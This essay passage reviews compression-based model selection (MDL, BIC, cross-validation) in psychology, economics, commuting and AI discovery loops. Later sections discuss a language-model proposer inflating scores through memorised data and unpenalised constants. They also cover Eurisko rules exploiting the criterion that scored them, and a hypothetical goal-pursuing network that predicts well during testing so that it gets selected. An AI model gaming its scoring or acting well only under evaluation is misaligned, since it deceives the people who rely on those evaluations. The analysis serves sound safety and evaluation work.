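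In another test, simulated people valued delayed payments. Under hyperbolic discounting, they can become more patient as the delay grows. Under the rival constant sensitivity model, they can become either more or less patient. Both models have two parameters.

The table shows how often each criterion found the true model. The psychological results are for the smaller of two sample sizes, 20.

| True model | Rival | AIC and BIC | Cross-validation | MDL |
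|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear integration | Fuzzy logical | 49% | not tested | 100% |
| Fuzzy logical | Linear integration | 100% | not tested | 89% |
| Prototype | Exemplar | 85% | not tested | 93% |
| Exemplar | Prototype | 98% | not tested | 96% |
| Expected utility | Dual theory | 48% | 68% | 99% |
| Dual theory | Expected utility | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| Hyperbolic | Constant sensitivity | 62% | 58% | over 99% |
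| Constant sensitivity | Hyperbolic | over 99% | 90% | 90% |

As with the Poisson and geometric models, AIC and BIC do badly when the less flexible model is true. MDL corrects this but sometimes favours the less flexible model too much, as it did against the fuzzy logical model. With a sample size of 150, MDL found the true model every time in the perception test, while AIC and BIC still missed the linear model in 17% of samples. In the categorisation test, all three criteria were right 99% of the time at that sample size.

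The discounting test could have been harder for MDL. In the main simulation, the simulated people who followed the constant-sensitivity model became less patient as the delay grew, a pattern that hyperbolic discounting cannot reproduce. If they had become slightly more patient instead, the two models would have fitted almost equally well, and MDL would probably have selected the wrong one.

Cross-validation's failures are more surprising, since it doesn't use parameter counts. Cueva traces them to the design of the experiment. In another simulation, the lotteries covered a narrow range of payoffs, so the answers contained little information about how people value money. When the true model was a one-parameter version of expected utility, cross-validation chose it only 56% of the time, compared with 88% for AIC and BIC and 99% for MDL. The true model's parameter was so poorly determined that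 its forecasts varied widely from one training sample to the next, while the wrong model's forecasts were more stable. Choosing the wrong model is not a mistake if the only goal is to predict more answers about the same narrow lotteries.

An experimenter can detect this weakness in advance from the MDL penalty, which depends on the design and not on participants' answers. With the narrow payoffs, the penalty was 0.3 bits for expected utility and 3.1 bits for its rival. The experimenter could respond to that gap by widening the range of payoffs before recruiting anyone, which seems to me a better use of the calculation than correcting the ranking afterwards.

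Parameter counts also don't reflect restrictions on order. Many psychological theories predict only that one task will be harder than another. A theory that puts three error rates in a fixed order still has three parameters, so AIC and BIC penalize it as much as a theory that allows any order. If each task has the same number of observations, only one in six combinations of rates fits the predicted order, so the MDL penalty is lower by log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

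Real data seldom come with a known answer, but psychologists agree on the result of a classic experiment in which people learned to sort eight objects into two categories under six different rules. Rule 1 is the easiest, rule 2 comes next, rules 3, 4 and 5 are about equally hard, and rule 6 is the hardest. Myung and colleagues used NML to group the six learning curves and got the same four groups. This grouping beat the best five-group division they list by about 14 bits. However, their model treats the 640 pooled answers behind each point as independent tosses of one coin, so differences between learners could make this lead less secure than it looks.

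Recovery studies of memory models are less encouraging for BIC. An earlier comparison had used BIC, among other measures, to argue against a fixed limit on how much people can hold in mind. Golding, Ma and Zhang repeated that comparison on simulated data in *Computational Model Selection fails to recover the capacity-limit in short-term memory recall*.

### When the approximation reverses the penalty

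The MDL results in the table rest on an approximation. A model's exact parametric complexity often takes too long to compute, so psychologists usually replace it with

(k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and I(θ) the Fisher information matrix for one observation. The integral measures how many distinguishable distributions the model contains. The result is in nats.

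For small samples, this formula can penalise a model more heavily than a larger model that contains it. Exact NML can't do that, because the larger model fits every data set at least as well. *Model selection by minimum description length* (Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder, 2014) explains when the reversal occurs. An extra parameter raises the first term by ½ ln(n/2π) but may lower the second. When it does, the decrease outweighs the increase below a certain sample size. The larger model then fits at least as well and has a smaller penalty, so it is selected whatever the data are.

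One of their examples concerns memory for where information came from. The smaller model assumes that people remember two sources equally well, while the larger model allows for a difference. The approximation needs at least 292 observations to penalise the larger model more than the smaller one, and 1,393 if only 5% of the test items are new. A published data set on patients with mania had 240 observations per group. Anyone who applied the approximation to it would conclude that memory for the two sources differed, even if the patients had performed identically on both. The error in the penalties could be as small as 0.14 bits.

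A model of how people remember who said what needs at least 2,568 observations, but three published experiments had only 1,920 each. Comparing decision strategies takes at least about 80 decisions per person, but some studies have classified people from as few as 15 responses.

The remedy is to calculate the minimum sample size first, and to compute exact NML if the sample is smaller than that. The reversal can't occur between models with equal numbers of parameters, so it doesn't affect the comparisons in the table. Heck and colleagues add that a large enough sample guarantees only the right order. In the decision example, the approximation was still far too low for one strategy at 150 observations.

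### Real choices between lotteries

Cueva also reanalysed an experiment by Bruhin and colleagues in which 179 people each valued 50 lotteries. The candidates ranged from a model with no free parameters, apart from the noise, to a version of prospect theory with four. In prospect theory, people can value gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. Cueva used each criterion to choose a model for each person, and the table shows how many people were assigned by each criterion to the three models chosen most often.

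| Criterion | One parameter, for probabilities | Two parameters, for probabilities | All four parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 86 | 56 | 15 |
| BIC | 49 | 70 | 44 |
| AIC | 29 | 53 | 76 |
| Cross-validation | 26 | 43 | 78 |

All the criteria support the conclusion that most people distort probabilities. The choice of criterion affects the conclusions about how complex the distortion is and whether the value of money matters too. To be preferred to the one-parameter model, the four-parameter model must improve the fit by 16.6 bits under MDL, 8.5 under BIC and 4.3 under AIC.

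Nobody knows these people's true models, so the table can't show which criterion is right. MDL did well in the simulations, which supports the simpler models, but those simulations matched its assumptions about noise. Cross-validation more directly measures how well a model predicts a person's next answer, although 50 answers give only a rough estimate of the model's error for each person.

MDL's large penalty also depends on a minimum noise level, which AIC and BIC don't require. Without a minimum, the complexity of these models is infinite. Cueva based the minimum on the precision of the experiment, which recorded each answer in steps of one twentieth of the lottery's range. This choice is sensible, but under the approximation, halving the minimum would add about one bit for each parameter other than the noise. That would put the four-parameter model another 3 bits behind the one-parameter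 model.

### A formula for commuting

Compression has also produced a good predictor from social data. Planners often estimate travel between towns with a gravity model, in which the flow of people rises with the two populations and falls with distance. Deep-learning models predict better by adding information such as the number of shops and schools, but are hard to interpret. *Human mobility is well described by closed-form gravity-like models* (Cabanas-Tirapu, Danús and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a short formula could predict as well.

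They used the search method of Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, who co-wrote the study, to find formulas with short description lengths for flows between municipalities in six US states. One of the formulas was

log T = A[1 + B((m₁ + C)(m₂ + D))^β / d]^ξ,

where T is the flow, m₁ and m₂ are the populations of the destination and the origin, d is the distance, and the other symbols are fitted parameters. The rivals included gravity models, a deep-learning model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The deep-learning model and the random forest used 39 features of each pair of places, while the formulas used three. In each state, the test flows connected municipalities that had played no part in the fitting.

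The formulas had the lowest typical error in four of the six states, whether error was measured in people or as a ratio of predicted to real flow. The random forest had the lowest in the other two. On relative error, the formulas and the random forest each did best in three states. Gravity models never did best on any measure. In a separate test on short trips within New York State, the formulas did best on every measure.

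This is strong evidence that a few variables and a well-chosen formula can do as well as a much larger model, but weaker evidence for judging models by description length. The study included no formulas selected by AIC or cross-validation, and it could not calculate a description length for the deep-learning model. It also evaluated three kinds of prediction from the formula search: the formula with the shortest description, the median of many formulas, and the single formula closest to that median. This gave the search more chances than the random forest to get the best result.

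The result for California shows why the choice of error measure matters. The formulas described most flows well but greatly overestimated a few very large ones, and their score for the overlap between predicted and real commuters fell almost to zero. This is probably because they predict the logarithm of the flow. On that scale, predicting twice the true flow is the same size of error for 10 people as for 100,000, but a transport planner would care much more about the second error.

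Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues found hundreds of formulas that performed well, most of them resembling a gravity model. The general gravity-like form is therefore better supported than any particular formula. Even an accurate formula of this kind is no help with some planning questions. For example, a new railway doesn't change the populations of two towns or the distance between them, so the formula predicts that it won't affect commuting.

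### Theories written as programs

Language models can also write theories of behaviour as short programs. As with the epidemic forecasts, the verdict on a theory can depend on whether the code length includes the program's text. In a hypothetical experiment, people make 300 choices each between two slot machines. A language model takes an existing theory of how people learn in this task and adds a tendency to repeat the last choice. The addition needs 100 characters of code, or about 200 bits at 2 bits per character, plus one parameter for the strength of the tendency.

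If each person has their own habit strength, encoding it takes about 4.1 bits per person. Suppose that adding habit to the model saves 0.02 bits per choice, or 6 bits per person. That leaves 1.9 bits per person to offset the added program text, so the addition shortens the total once the study has about 106 people. If it saves only 0.01 bits per choice, or 3 bits per person, it never shortens the total, however many people take part. But if one habit strength fits everyone, even the smaller saving is enough with about 70 people.

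A BIC calculated for each person penalises parameters but not program length, so a language model could lower it by writing a long program with few parameters. Held-out likelihood, the probability a fitted model assigns to new choices, penalises neither. It tests forecasts well if the choices are new. Many psychological data sets are public, and papers about them may be in a language model's training data, so data from new participants provide a safer test.

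Compression-based scores cannot establish that a variable called "habit" measures habit. The variable could improve the fit because it tracks fatigue or inattention instead. To tell which it measures, a psychologist would need an experiment that changed one of the three and held the others constant.

### Weak effects and changing populations

Even good social theories often compress very little. Cueva gives an example from an experiment by Miettinen and colleagues, in which 96 people chose whether to cooperate with a partner at each point in a short game. There were eight possible strategies, so encoding each person's strategy without a theory takes 3 bits. The best of five theories, which assumed that people care partly about what would happen if everyone acted as they do, took 2.68 bits per person. Pure self-interest took 3.16 bits, more than using no theory.

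The best theory's saving of 11% is small compared with what physicists achieve, but it is about 45% of the saving that was available, because even a code based on the observed frequencies of the eight strategies takes 2.29 bits. Cueva proposes dividing by the available saving in this way, which reasonably addresses the worry about comparing noisy and precise fields. The method works best when there are few possible outcomes, because the available saving is hard to estimate for richer data.

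Noise can also make an overly simple formula score best. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo consider this reasonable, because the simpler formula predicts almost as well as the true one. Choosing the simpler formula is less reasonable when a government is deciding whether to offer a treatment to millions of people, because a benefit too small to improve anyone's individual forecast may still be worth having.

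Large samples bring the opposite problem. Grünwald and Navarro (2009), in *NML, Bayes and true distributions*, mention that social data are full of weak correlations. If two survey questions have a correlation of 0.02, using one to predict the other saves about 0.0003 bits per person. Once the survey has about 25,000 people, the total saving matches the bits needed to encode the extra parameter. In a much larger survey, almost any variable could shorten the description of almost any other, but few of these correlations would reflect causes that a policy could use.

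Populations also change, and Grünwald and Navarro point out that no method of choosing a model will predict well if the process behind the data can change arbitrarily. The practical response is to test models on the kind of change users expect, for example by fitting them in one country and scoring them in another. In a comment on Lange and Singmann (2020), *Using cross-validation to evaluate model components*, Jay Myung calls AIC, BIC, ordinary cross-validation and even MDL "postdictive" measures. A model that compresses one group's answers well may have captured only what was peculiar to that group.

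### A compression contest for sociology

James Bowery thinks that social scientists should settle their disputes by compression. In 2005, he suggested a prize for compressing Wikipedia. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took up the idea and has awarded the Hutter Prize since 2006. *The Foundation World Model That Might Have Been* proposes a similar contest for social data, in which the winner is the smallest program that reproduces the data set exactly.

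The contest would have three stages:

1. A prize of $20,000 for compressing 100 megabytes of US government data within six months.
2. Prizes of $200,000 for a gigabyte chosen by opposing schools of thought, over a year.
3. Prizes of $2 million for ten gigabytes from a still wider range of contributors, over two years.

Bowery's main argument is that subjective criteria give judges the power to favour their friends, whereas anyone can run a program and check the size of a file. Bowery accepts that choosing the data is subjective, but argues that choosing the best model of those data need not be. In the second stage, each school would have to model the biases it sees in its opponents' data, because a good account of a bias lets the data be compressed further.

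Much of this is sensible. A contestant who must reproduce every column can't report only the results that suit a theory, and the contest would reward people for describing errors in the data instead of deleting awkward cases. Bowery is also right that it doesn't matter much that the shortest possible program can't be found, since a contest needs only the shortest one found so far. As in Burfoot's scheme, the choice of programming language would matter mainly in a close contest.

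But social theories would account for very little of the score in such a large data set. If a new theory of unemployment saved 0.05 bits on each monthly figure for 3,000 counties over 20 years, it would save 36,000 bits in total, or 0.0045% of a 100-megabyte archive. A better way to encode rounded numbers or repeated identifiers might save 0.1%, over 20 times as much, and the prize would then reward expertise in file formats rather than in social science.

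The choice of data is also harder to separate from the choice of model than Bowery suggests. A topic with ten times as many records has roughly ten times as much influence on which model wins. Whoever selects the data therefore decides which parts of society a model has to explain well, and opposing schools would have a reason to submit as much data as possible.

Compression would not always identify which source is biased. If one survey consistently reports figures 5 points higher than another, a program that treats the first as 5 points too high will be about as long as one that treats the second as 5 points too low. A third survey would help only if it didn't share the bias.

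A program that generates a time series does not necessarily expose the causes of that series, contrary to Bowery's boldest claim. Morning umbrella sales may help predict afternoon rain, and a program that uses them will be shorter, but banning umbrella sales would not prevent rain. This is the most serious objection for a project meant to find out how to limit concentrations of power.

The contest would also still need human judgement, since Bowery wants judges to check that the winning program explains its model. I would still run the first stage, because $20,000 is a small price for finding out what sort of program wins. It would be more informative with a second prize for predicting the next year's figures, with each topic scored separately so that a program's score on unemployment didn't depend on how well it handled file formats.

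## Compression scores inside AI discovery systems

A working AI scientist ranks its world models as one step in a loop. The ranking affects which models the system keeps, which experiment it runs next and when it looks for new ideas, so a biased score can distort the data it collects as well as its choice of model.

### A loop of proposals and experiments

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system built around such a loop, MDA for short. One of its tests is ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. For each reaction, MDA has to find a formula for the reaction's speed. There are seven inputs, among them temperature, acidity and the concentration of the substrate, the substance that the enzyme acts on. The loop works as follows:

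1. MDA starts with three measurements, nine standard rate laws and up to 12 more laws that a language model proposes.
2. It fits each law to the data and gives it a weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2). A BIC lower by 6 makes a law about 20 times as probable.
3. It runs the experiment on which the weighted laws disagree most.
4. It checks the errors of the leading law. If the median relative error is too large, the language model receives the data and the errors and proposes six new laws.
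5. It drops the laws with the lowest weights, keeps at most 24, and goes back to step 2.

After 22 chosen experiments, the law with the highest weight predicts reaction speeds under new conditions, and the final score is the error in those predictions. Murphy doesn't score MDA on whether it finds the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict the same outcomes.

With 25 measurements, 78% of MDA's runs met the benchmark's accuracy threshold, compared with 16% for LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with a search for formulas. With 15 measurements, adding the language model's proposals to the nine standard laws raised MDA's share of successful runs by 33 percentage points. In a smaller test on 12 of the reactions, choosing experiments by disagreement left about a third as much error as choosing them at random. The proposals and the choice of experiments therefore account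 for much of MDA's success, so the overall result provides little evidence for or against BIC.

In step 4, Murphy checks the median error so that a few outliers don't trigger a search for new laws, but a law that is badly wrong in a third of the experiments can still have a small median error and pass.

### Two wrong laws

Murphy lists some of the laws that MDA selected after 15 measurements. In one reaction, an inhibitor slows the enzyme and temperature affects the speed. MDA found the true law but multiplied it by three extra factors, for acidity, the reaction's product and a second substrate. The resulting law still predicted well, with an error of 0.033, below the 0.05 threshold. But it is wrong as an explanation, because it implies that three irrelevant quantities affect the reaction.

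BIC easily leads to this kind of mistake when there are so few data. If each extra factor has one parameter, BIC's total penalty for the three is 5.9 bits with 15 measurements. A rough calculation, treating the formulas as ordinary regressions, suggests that three useless parameters would improve the fit enough to offset that penalty in about 20% of data sets if the noise level has to be estimated, as in MDA's main runs, and in about 4% if it is known. Murphy also tried fixing the noise level and found better predictions from the first few measurements, although the difference had mostly disappeared by the fifteenth.

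MDA's other mistake was on a reaction whose speed follows a power law:

true law: kEx^α

MDA's law: kExⁿ / (Kⁿ + xⁿ).

Here x is the substrate concentration, E is the amount of enzyme, and the other symbols are parameters. MDA's law levels off at high concentrations, and its error of 0.115 was too large to pass. LLM-AutoSciLab passed with an error of 0.018 using a power law. That formula was simple in form but not short, because it had an exponent for each of the seven inputs, even though several exponents were close to zero. On the reaction with the inhibitor, LLM-AutoSciLab produced another seven-input power law, with temperature raised to the power 25.8, and failed badly.

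BIC probably didn't cause MDA's failure here. The true law has one parameter fewer than the law MDA chose, so BIC should have ranked it higher unless it fitted worse. More likely, the language model never proposed the true law, and BIC can only rank laws that have been proposed. MDA's law could have imitated a power law, but only with an enormous K. For an exponent of about 0.35, which LLM-AutoSciLab found, K would have to be about 460,000 times the substrate concentration to come within 1% of the power law. Any range for K that looked chemically plausible would have excluded such a value.

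### How much the penalty matters

Murphy doesn't test the effect of removing only the complexity penalty. The closest experiment involved predicting which students would answer which questions correctly. With six students, six questions and only eight observed answers, MDA gave most of the weight to a model in which every answer was equally likely to be right, rather than to the true model, which had an ability for each student and two parameters for each question. In a larger example with 16 students, 12 questions and 150 answers per round, the weight moved to more complex models as answers accumulated, and eventually to the true one. A complexity penalty should behave this way, but both examples used a fixed set of models, and the larger one was a single simulated data set.

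MDA can also replace BIC with a fuller estimate of the marginal likelihood. On the 12 chemical reactions, BIC had about a third of the fuller estimate's error after 15 measurements. That comparison isn't clean, because the fuller version also included an additional penalty of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per parameter. Murphy compared the two methods on simulated neurons, using the same candidate models and data. BIC had 11% less error in one comparison and 11% more in another, and neither difference was statistically clear.

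The noise model made a much larger difference than the exact form of the penalty. It also mattered more in the regressions with easy points. A neuron's voltage depends on channels that open and close at random, and models that left out this randomness had about three times the error of those that simulated it. In a test with two candidate mechanisms, the likelihood computed without random channels strongly favoured the wrong mechanism when the neuron had fewer than about 1,000 channels. The simulation-based likelihood favoured the right one at every noise level tested.

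MDA's weights can look far more conclusive than they are. In a test on simulated diabetes patients, the simulator had 13 hidden quantities and a candidate model could have at most six, so no candidate could be true. Yet after six experiments on one patient, a single model had 99.81% of the weight, which reflects only how it compares with the other models in the pool. Murphy therefore describes the weights as approximate and doesn't treat them as calibrated probabilities.

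### An audit of 252 relations

In *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, Mao and Zou (2026) used a compression score to audit relations that a discovery program had already accepted. The program searches public archives of measurements for relations between variables, such as a planet's speed and its distance from the Sun. It keeps a relation if a fitted formula predicts held-out data well enough, usually by explaining at least half the variance. It had kept 252 by the time of the audit. No language model proposed, accepted or graded any of them, so the audit provides evidence about the score but not about how a language model might exploit it.

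For each relation, Mao and Zou divided the bits needed to record the data without the formula by the bits needed with it, including the formula itself. A ratio of 1 means no saving. Before ranking the relations, they labelled known laws and identities (relations that hold because two measurements describe the same thing). All eight relations with a ratio above 1.5 had such a label, including the law linking orbital speed to distance for four planets and two formulas for the spectral lines of hydrogen. But 216 relations, or 86%, had a ratio of 1 or less. Mao and Zou conclude that the program had mostly collected statistical regularities, although its written charter described compression as the common value of its knowledge.

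Mao and Zou report 13 labels but list 14. This hardly affects the result. If the labels were unrelated to the ratio, the chance that the eight relations with the highest ratios would all be labelled is about 4 in a trillion with 13 labels and 8 in a trillion with 14. Repetition matters more, since seven of the labels are the same orbital law for different planets, and one formula for damped oscillations accounts for 170 of the 252 relations. After they merged repeated forms, 62 relations were left, and the four labelled ones still had the four highest ratios.

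The ratio is only a rough guide to lawfulness. The orbital law has a ratio of 4.62 for Mercury and 1.22 for Uranus, although it is equally true of both. An identity for the volume of a crystal's repeating unit, which is true by geometry, has a ratio of 2.19. The Gutenberg–Richter law, an empirical law describing how often earthquakes of different sizes occur, has a ratio of only 1.24.

### Digits that no theory could predict

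A formula that explains 90% of the variance leaves errors with a tenth of the original variance. If the errors are normally distributed, this saves ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.66 bits per observation. Over 1,000 observations it saves about 1,660 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to describe the formula. That is a very large lead compared with those in the earlier sections, yet Mao and Zou give such a formula a ratio of only 1.06.

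The ratio is low because every value is recorded in steps of a millionth of its standard deviation. At that precision a value takes about 22 bits, and most of those bits describe tiny differences that nothing could predict. The table shows how the ratio for the same formula depends on the recording step, excluding the bits needed to encode the formula.

| Step, as a share of the standard deviation | Bits per value without the formula | Bits with it | Saving | Ratio |
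|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 12.0 | 10.4 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
| One millionth | 22.0 | 20.3 | 1.66 | 1.08 |
| One trillionth | 41.9 | 40.2 | 1.66 | 1.04 |

The saving is the same in every row. Finer steps add the same number of unpredictable digits to both descriptions, which brings the ratio closer to 1, but an exact relation predicts the extra digits too. Mao and Zou found that finer steps widened the gap between exact and statistical relations, and they count this as evidence that their result is robust. It could equally be a reason to distrust the ratio, since the gap depends on how many digits someone chose to record.

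The evidence can therefore be strong even when the ratio is near 1. Mao and Zou give a neural model of protein structure as their example of a predictor that compresses nothing. It explains 54% of the variance and has a ratio of 1.004. Even that ratio would mean a net saving of about 88 bits over 1,000 observations. Some of the 216 relations with ratios at or below 1 may save nothing once the bits needed to state their formulas are counted, especially if they are based on little data. They would be easier to judge by the number of bits saved.

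In noisy fields, the ratio is close to useless as a test of whether a theory is true. Reaching 1.5 requires errors smaller than about 0.6% of the outcome's standard deviation, even if the formula itself takes no bits. If measurement error accounts for 10% of the variance in a medical outcome, even a perfect theory can't score above 1.08. Mao and Zou acknowledge that a law observed noisily would count as merely statistical until the measurements improved. They have also registered a prediction that new relations from protein and chemical data will stay at or below 1.5 unless they are identities or conservation laws. This prediction is a weak test of the grading, because noisy data would keep almost any relation below 1.5 whether or not it was a law.

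A fairer measure would divide the saving by the largest saving possible, as Cueva proposes for economic theories. If repeated measurements show that noise accounts for 10% of the variance, the most any theory can save is 1.66 bits per observation. A theory that explains 85% of the variance saves 1.37 bits, or 82% of what is possible. This measure requires an estimate of the noise, but the score no longer depends on the number of recorded digits.

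### King's division of labour

King suggests that a future AI scientist use stacking to make forecasts and use minimum message length, a two-part code, to search for short programs that might be laws.

King wants the second score because stacking gives only a mixture, but a scientist needs a single compact theory, or a short list of them, to inspect and test. King also wants the system to record anomalies and failed predictive checks, in case the whole list is inadequate.

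King's proposal fits the evidence better than using one score for everything. It also relies less on compression, because it treats a short formula as a candidate for further testing rather than a conclusion. King concedes that it doesn't remove the dependence on language.

King doesn't explain what to do when the two scores disagree, which is probably when having both would be most useful. Suppose message length selects a law for an enzyme with no temperature term, while stacking gives 40% of the weight to a law that has one. The temperature term may improve the forecasts but save fewer bits in encoding the data than it takes to state. A chemist could use the weighted mixture of laws to forecast the next batch and vary the temperature in the next experiment.

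MDA would be a convenient place to try this, since it already keeps a pool of explicit laws and looks for experiments that distinguish between them. Murphy mentions weighting the laws by how well they predict new data, as an alternative to marginal likelihoods, but leaves it for future work.

### How a strong proposer can win unfairly

A model can get an undeserved score without anyone trying to cheat. Murphy found a case in LLM-AutoSciLab. With ten measurements, the program kept choosing power laws with almost as many constants as data points. It was judging these power laws by their errors on the data used to fit them, but other formulas by their errors on held-out data. Scoring every formula on the same held-out data reduced the prediction error about ninefold.

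That was a fixable bug. Other advantages come from the proposer's capability and grow as AI systems improve.

A language model may have been trained on the data, or on papers about them. For example, it might write a model of hospital admissions that includes a surge in December 2021 because its training data described that winter. If the evaluators hold out that winter as a test, the admissions model will appear to have predicted the surge. A two-part code gives some protection because it counts the length of the program, which has to include the surge. Specifying one week in five years takes 8 bits, and the size of the surge takes several more, so including it improves the score only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than that. A held-out score ignores these extra bits, as does a prequential code that treats the program as already known. The two-part code would lose its protection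 too if evaluators measured the program's length using the language model's own probabilities, since that model may assign a memorised detail a high probability.

The safeguard is to collect the test data after the system submits its model. Google's real-time disease forecasts met this condition. Simulated benchmarks can get close to it by using unfamiliar laws. NewtonBench, which Murphy describes, alters well-known laws of physics so that remembering the textbook isn't enough. Murphy's own neuron benchmark has five unusual mechanisms and one from the textbooks for comparison. These benchmarks will need replacing because, once published, they can end up in the training data of the next language model.

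An AI system can fairly use a general law it remembers, just as a chemist can recognise a standard enzyme curve, because the law still has to fit the new data. Remembering the law becomes a problem when someone uses the result to measure how good the system is at discovery.

Constants can also contain information that a compression score undercounts. A number with 300 decimal digits holds about 1,000 bits, enough to record every outcome of 1,000 coin tosses, but the BIC penalty for one fitted parameter in a sample of that size is only 5 bits. If the language model writes the number directly into the formula, BIC adds no penalty, because it counts only the parameters that remain to be fitted. This can happen unintentionally, since a proposer that has seen the data may write 0.353 as an exponent simply because that value works.

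The remedy is a fixed language in which every number takes up bits. *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2019) describes an early system built on this principle. The system learned theories of motion from simulated worlds and then tried to replace fitted constants with simple fractions. In its encoding, the fraction m/n takes log₂[(1 + |m|)n] bits, so 3/2 takes 3 bits. The fitted value 1.4999917 takes about 14.6 bits at the precision used in one of the paper's examples. If 3/2 predicts almost as well, the system saves more than 11 bits by using it. Wu and Tegmark report that the system usually recovered whole-number and fractional constants exactly.

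The ranges a proposer sets for parameters are harder to control. In some versions of MDA, the language model writes a range for each parameter after it has seen the data, and the marginal likelihood treats that range as a prior. If the language model made the ranges of five parameters ten times narrower around their best values, the law's score would improve by 16.6 bits and its weight would be multiplied by 100,000, even though it fit the data no better. Murphy points out this problem and suggests either fixing the ranges in advance from the physical units and the type of mechanism, or scoring a new range only on later data.

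Libraries raise the same issue on a larger scale, since a model can be short because it calls functions whose length the score leaves out. AM, an early discovery program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, shows how hard this can be to notice. It seemed to invent mathematical concepts by making random changes to small programs. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) attributes much of this apparent creativity to the programming language, in which random changes often happened to produce meaningful mathematics. AM's successor, Eurisko, could revise its own rules for judging what was worth pursuing, and some of its rules exploited the criterion that scored them.

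A system that can change its own library or scoring rule needs a stricter test than one that only proposes formulas. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) recommends testing such changes both separately and inside the full discovery loop, on tasks from outside the system. For compression scores, it would be reasonable to freeze the language during each round of comparisons. New functions could enter the library between rounds if they shortened models of data that the system hadn't chosen.

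Repeated scoring on the same data favors whoever tries most often. If MDA requested six laws after each of its 22 experiments, it could score 153 laws, including the initial ones. The search bound would then require a penalty of at least 7.3 bits, and more because the language model sees the data before it writes. MDA's weights include no such penalty. MDA also checks newly proposed laws against the measurements that prompted them, which Murphy acknowledges tests fit, not prediction. The final experiments are new to the system, so they protect the published result, but not the weights MDA uses along the way.

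Penalizing a model's compression score for the search that produced it requires a complete log of what the system tried, including models it rejected before anyone saw them. Without this log, new data are the only dependable protection against scores inflated by search. The same is true for a public leaderboard where many teams test their systems on the same held-out experiments, even if each team submits only once.

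### Short predictors outside the tested range

Suppose that all these safeguards work and the shortest model also predicts new data well. It may still be a mistake to trust it under conditions that nobody has tested. Many enzyme reactions speed up as the substrate concentration x rises and then level off, but in some of them too much substrate slows the reaction down again. Two possible laws are

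x / (1 + x) and x / (1 + x + x²/100).

For concentrations up to 1, the two laws' predictions differ by at most 0.5%. If the second law is true and each measurement has an error of about 5%, including the extra term would save less than one bit over 100 measurements in this range, but encoding its parameter alone would take more than 3 bits. Compression therefore favors the shorter law, even though that law predicts twice the true speed at a concentration of 100.

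A preference for brevity has a consistent bias. It removes effects that are small within the tested range, including those that become large outside it, so it tends to favor models that predict nothing new will happen there. Longer laws are no safer, though, so nobody should choose a model just because it is longer. Someone could just as easily add a term that makes the reaction speed up at high concentrations, and the data would support it equally badly.

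A better reply is to test the range that matters. A single measurement at a concentration of 100 would easily separate these two laws, and MDA's method of choosing experiments by disagreement would tend to select it. This works only if the longer law is still in the pool and has enough weight to affect the choice. When MDA's confidence is high, it keeps only six laws, and Murphy concedes that it may discard a law that would have been useful later. It would be safer to keep some low-ranked laws that make different predictions, particularly about conditions that could be dangerous. Some experiments are also impossible or unethical, such as giving a patient a potentially fatal dose.

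Another advantage of explicit formulas is that people can read them. A chemist reading the first law would know that it leaves out slowing at high concentrations and could ask whether that matters for this enzyme. This is a good reason to prefer short models, but the benefit depends on the reader's knowledge, not on code length.

The argument becomes more worrying when the candidates are large programs or neural networks. Such a candidate might contain a system with its own goals that predicts accurately during testing so that people will select it. Its test predictions would be as good as an ordinary model's, and it could even be shorter, since a general method of reasoning may take fewer bits to write down than a long list of facts about the world. No code length calculated from the test data would distinguish it from an ordinary model.

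It is implausible that the formulas in this section contain a system that pursues goals. An equation with a dozen symbols is too short to describe one, and a fixed language of equations rules one out in advance. A limit on computing time would also count against a program that has to reason its way to each prediction. But these restrictions are not enough to rule out such a system in a large neural network that can do a great deal of computation within the time limit. A good compression score for that network is evidence about its predictions under the tested conditions, and anyone planning to let it control something important would need other evidence that it is safe.

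Davidad's plan to keep several models and judge actions by the worst case among them would reduce the risk from a single misleading model. But it helps only if at least one of the remaining models predicts the danger, so the rule for discarding models matters as much as the rule for ranking them.
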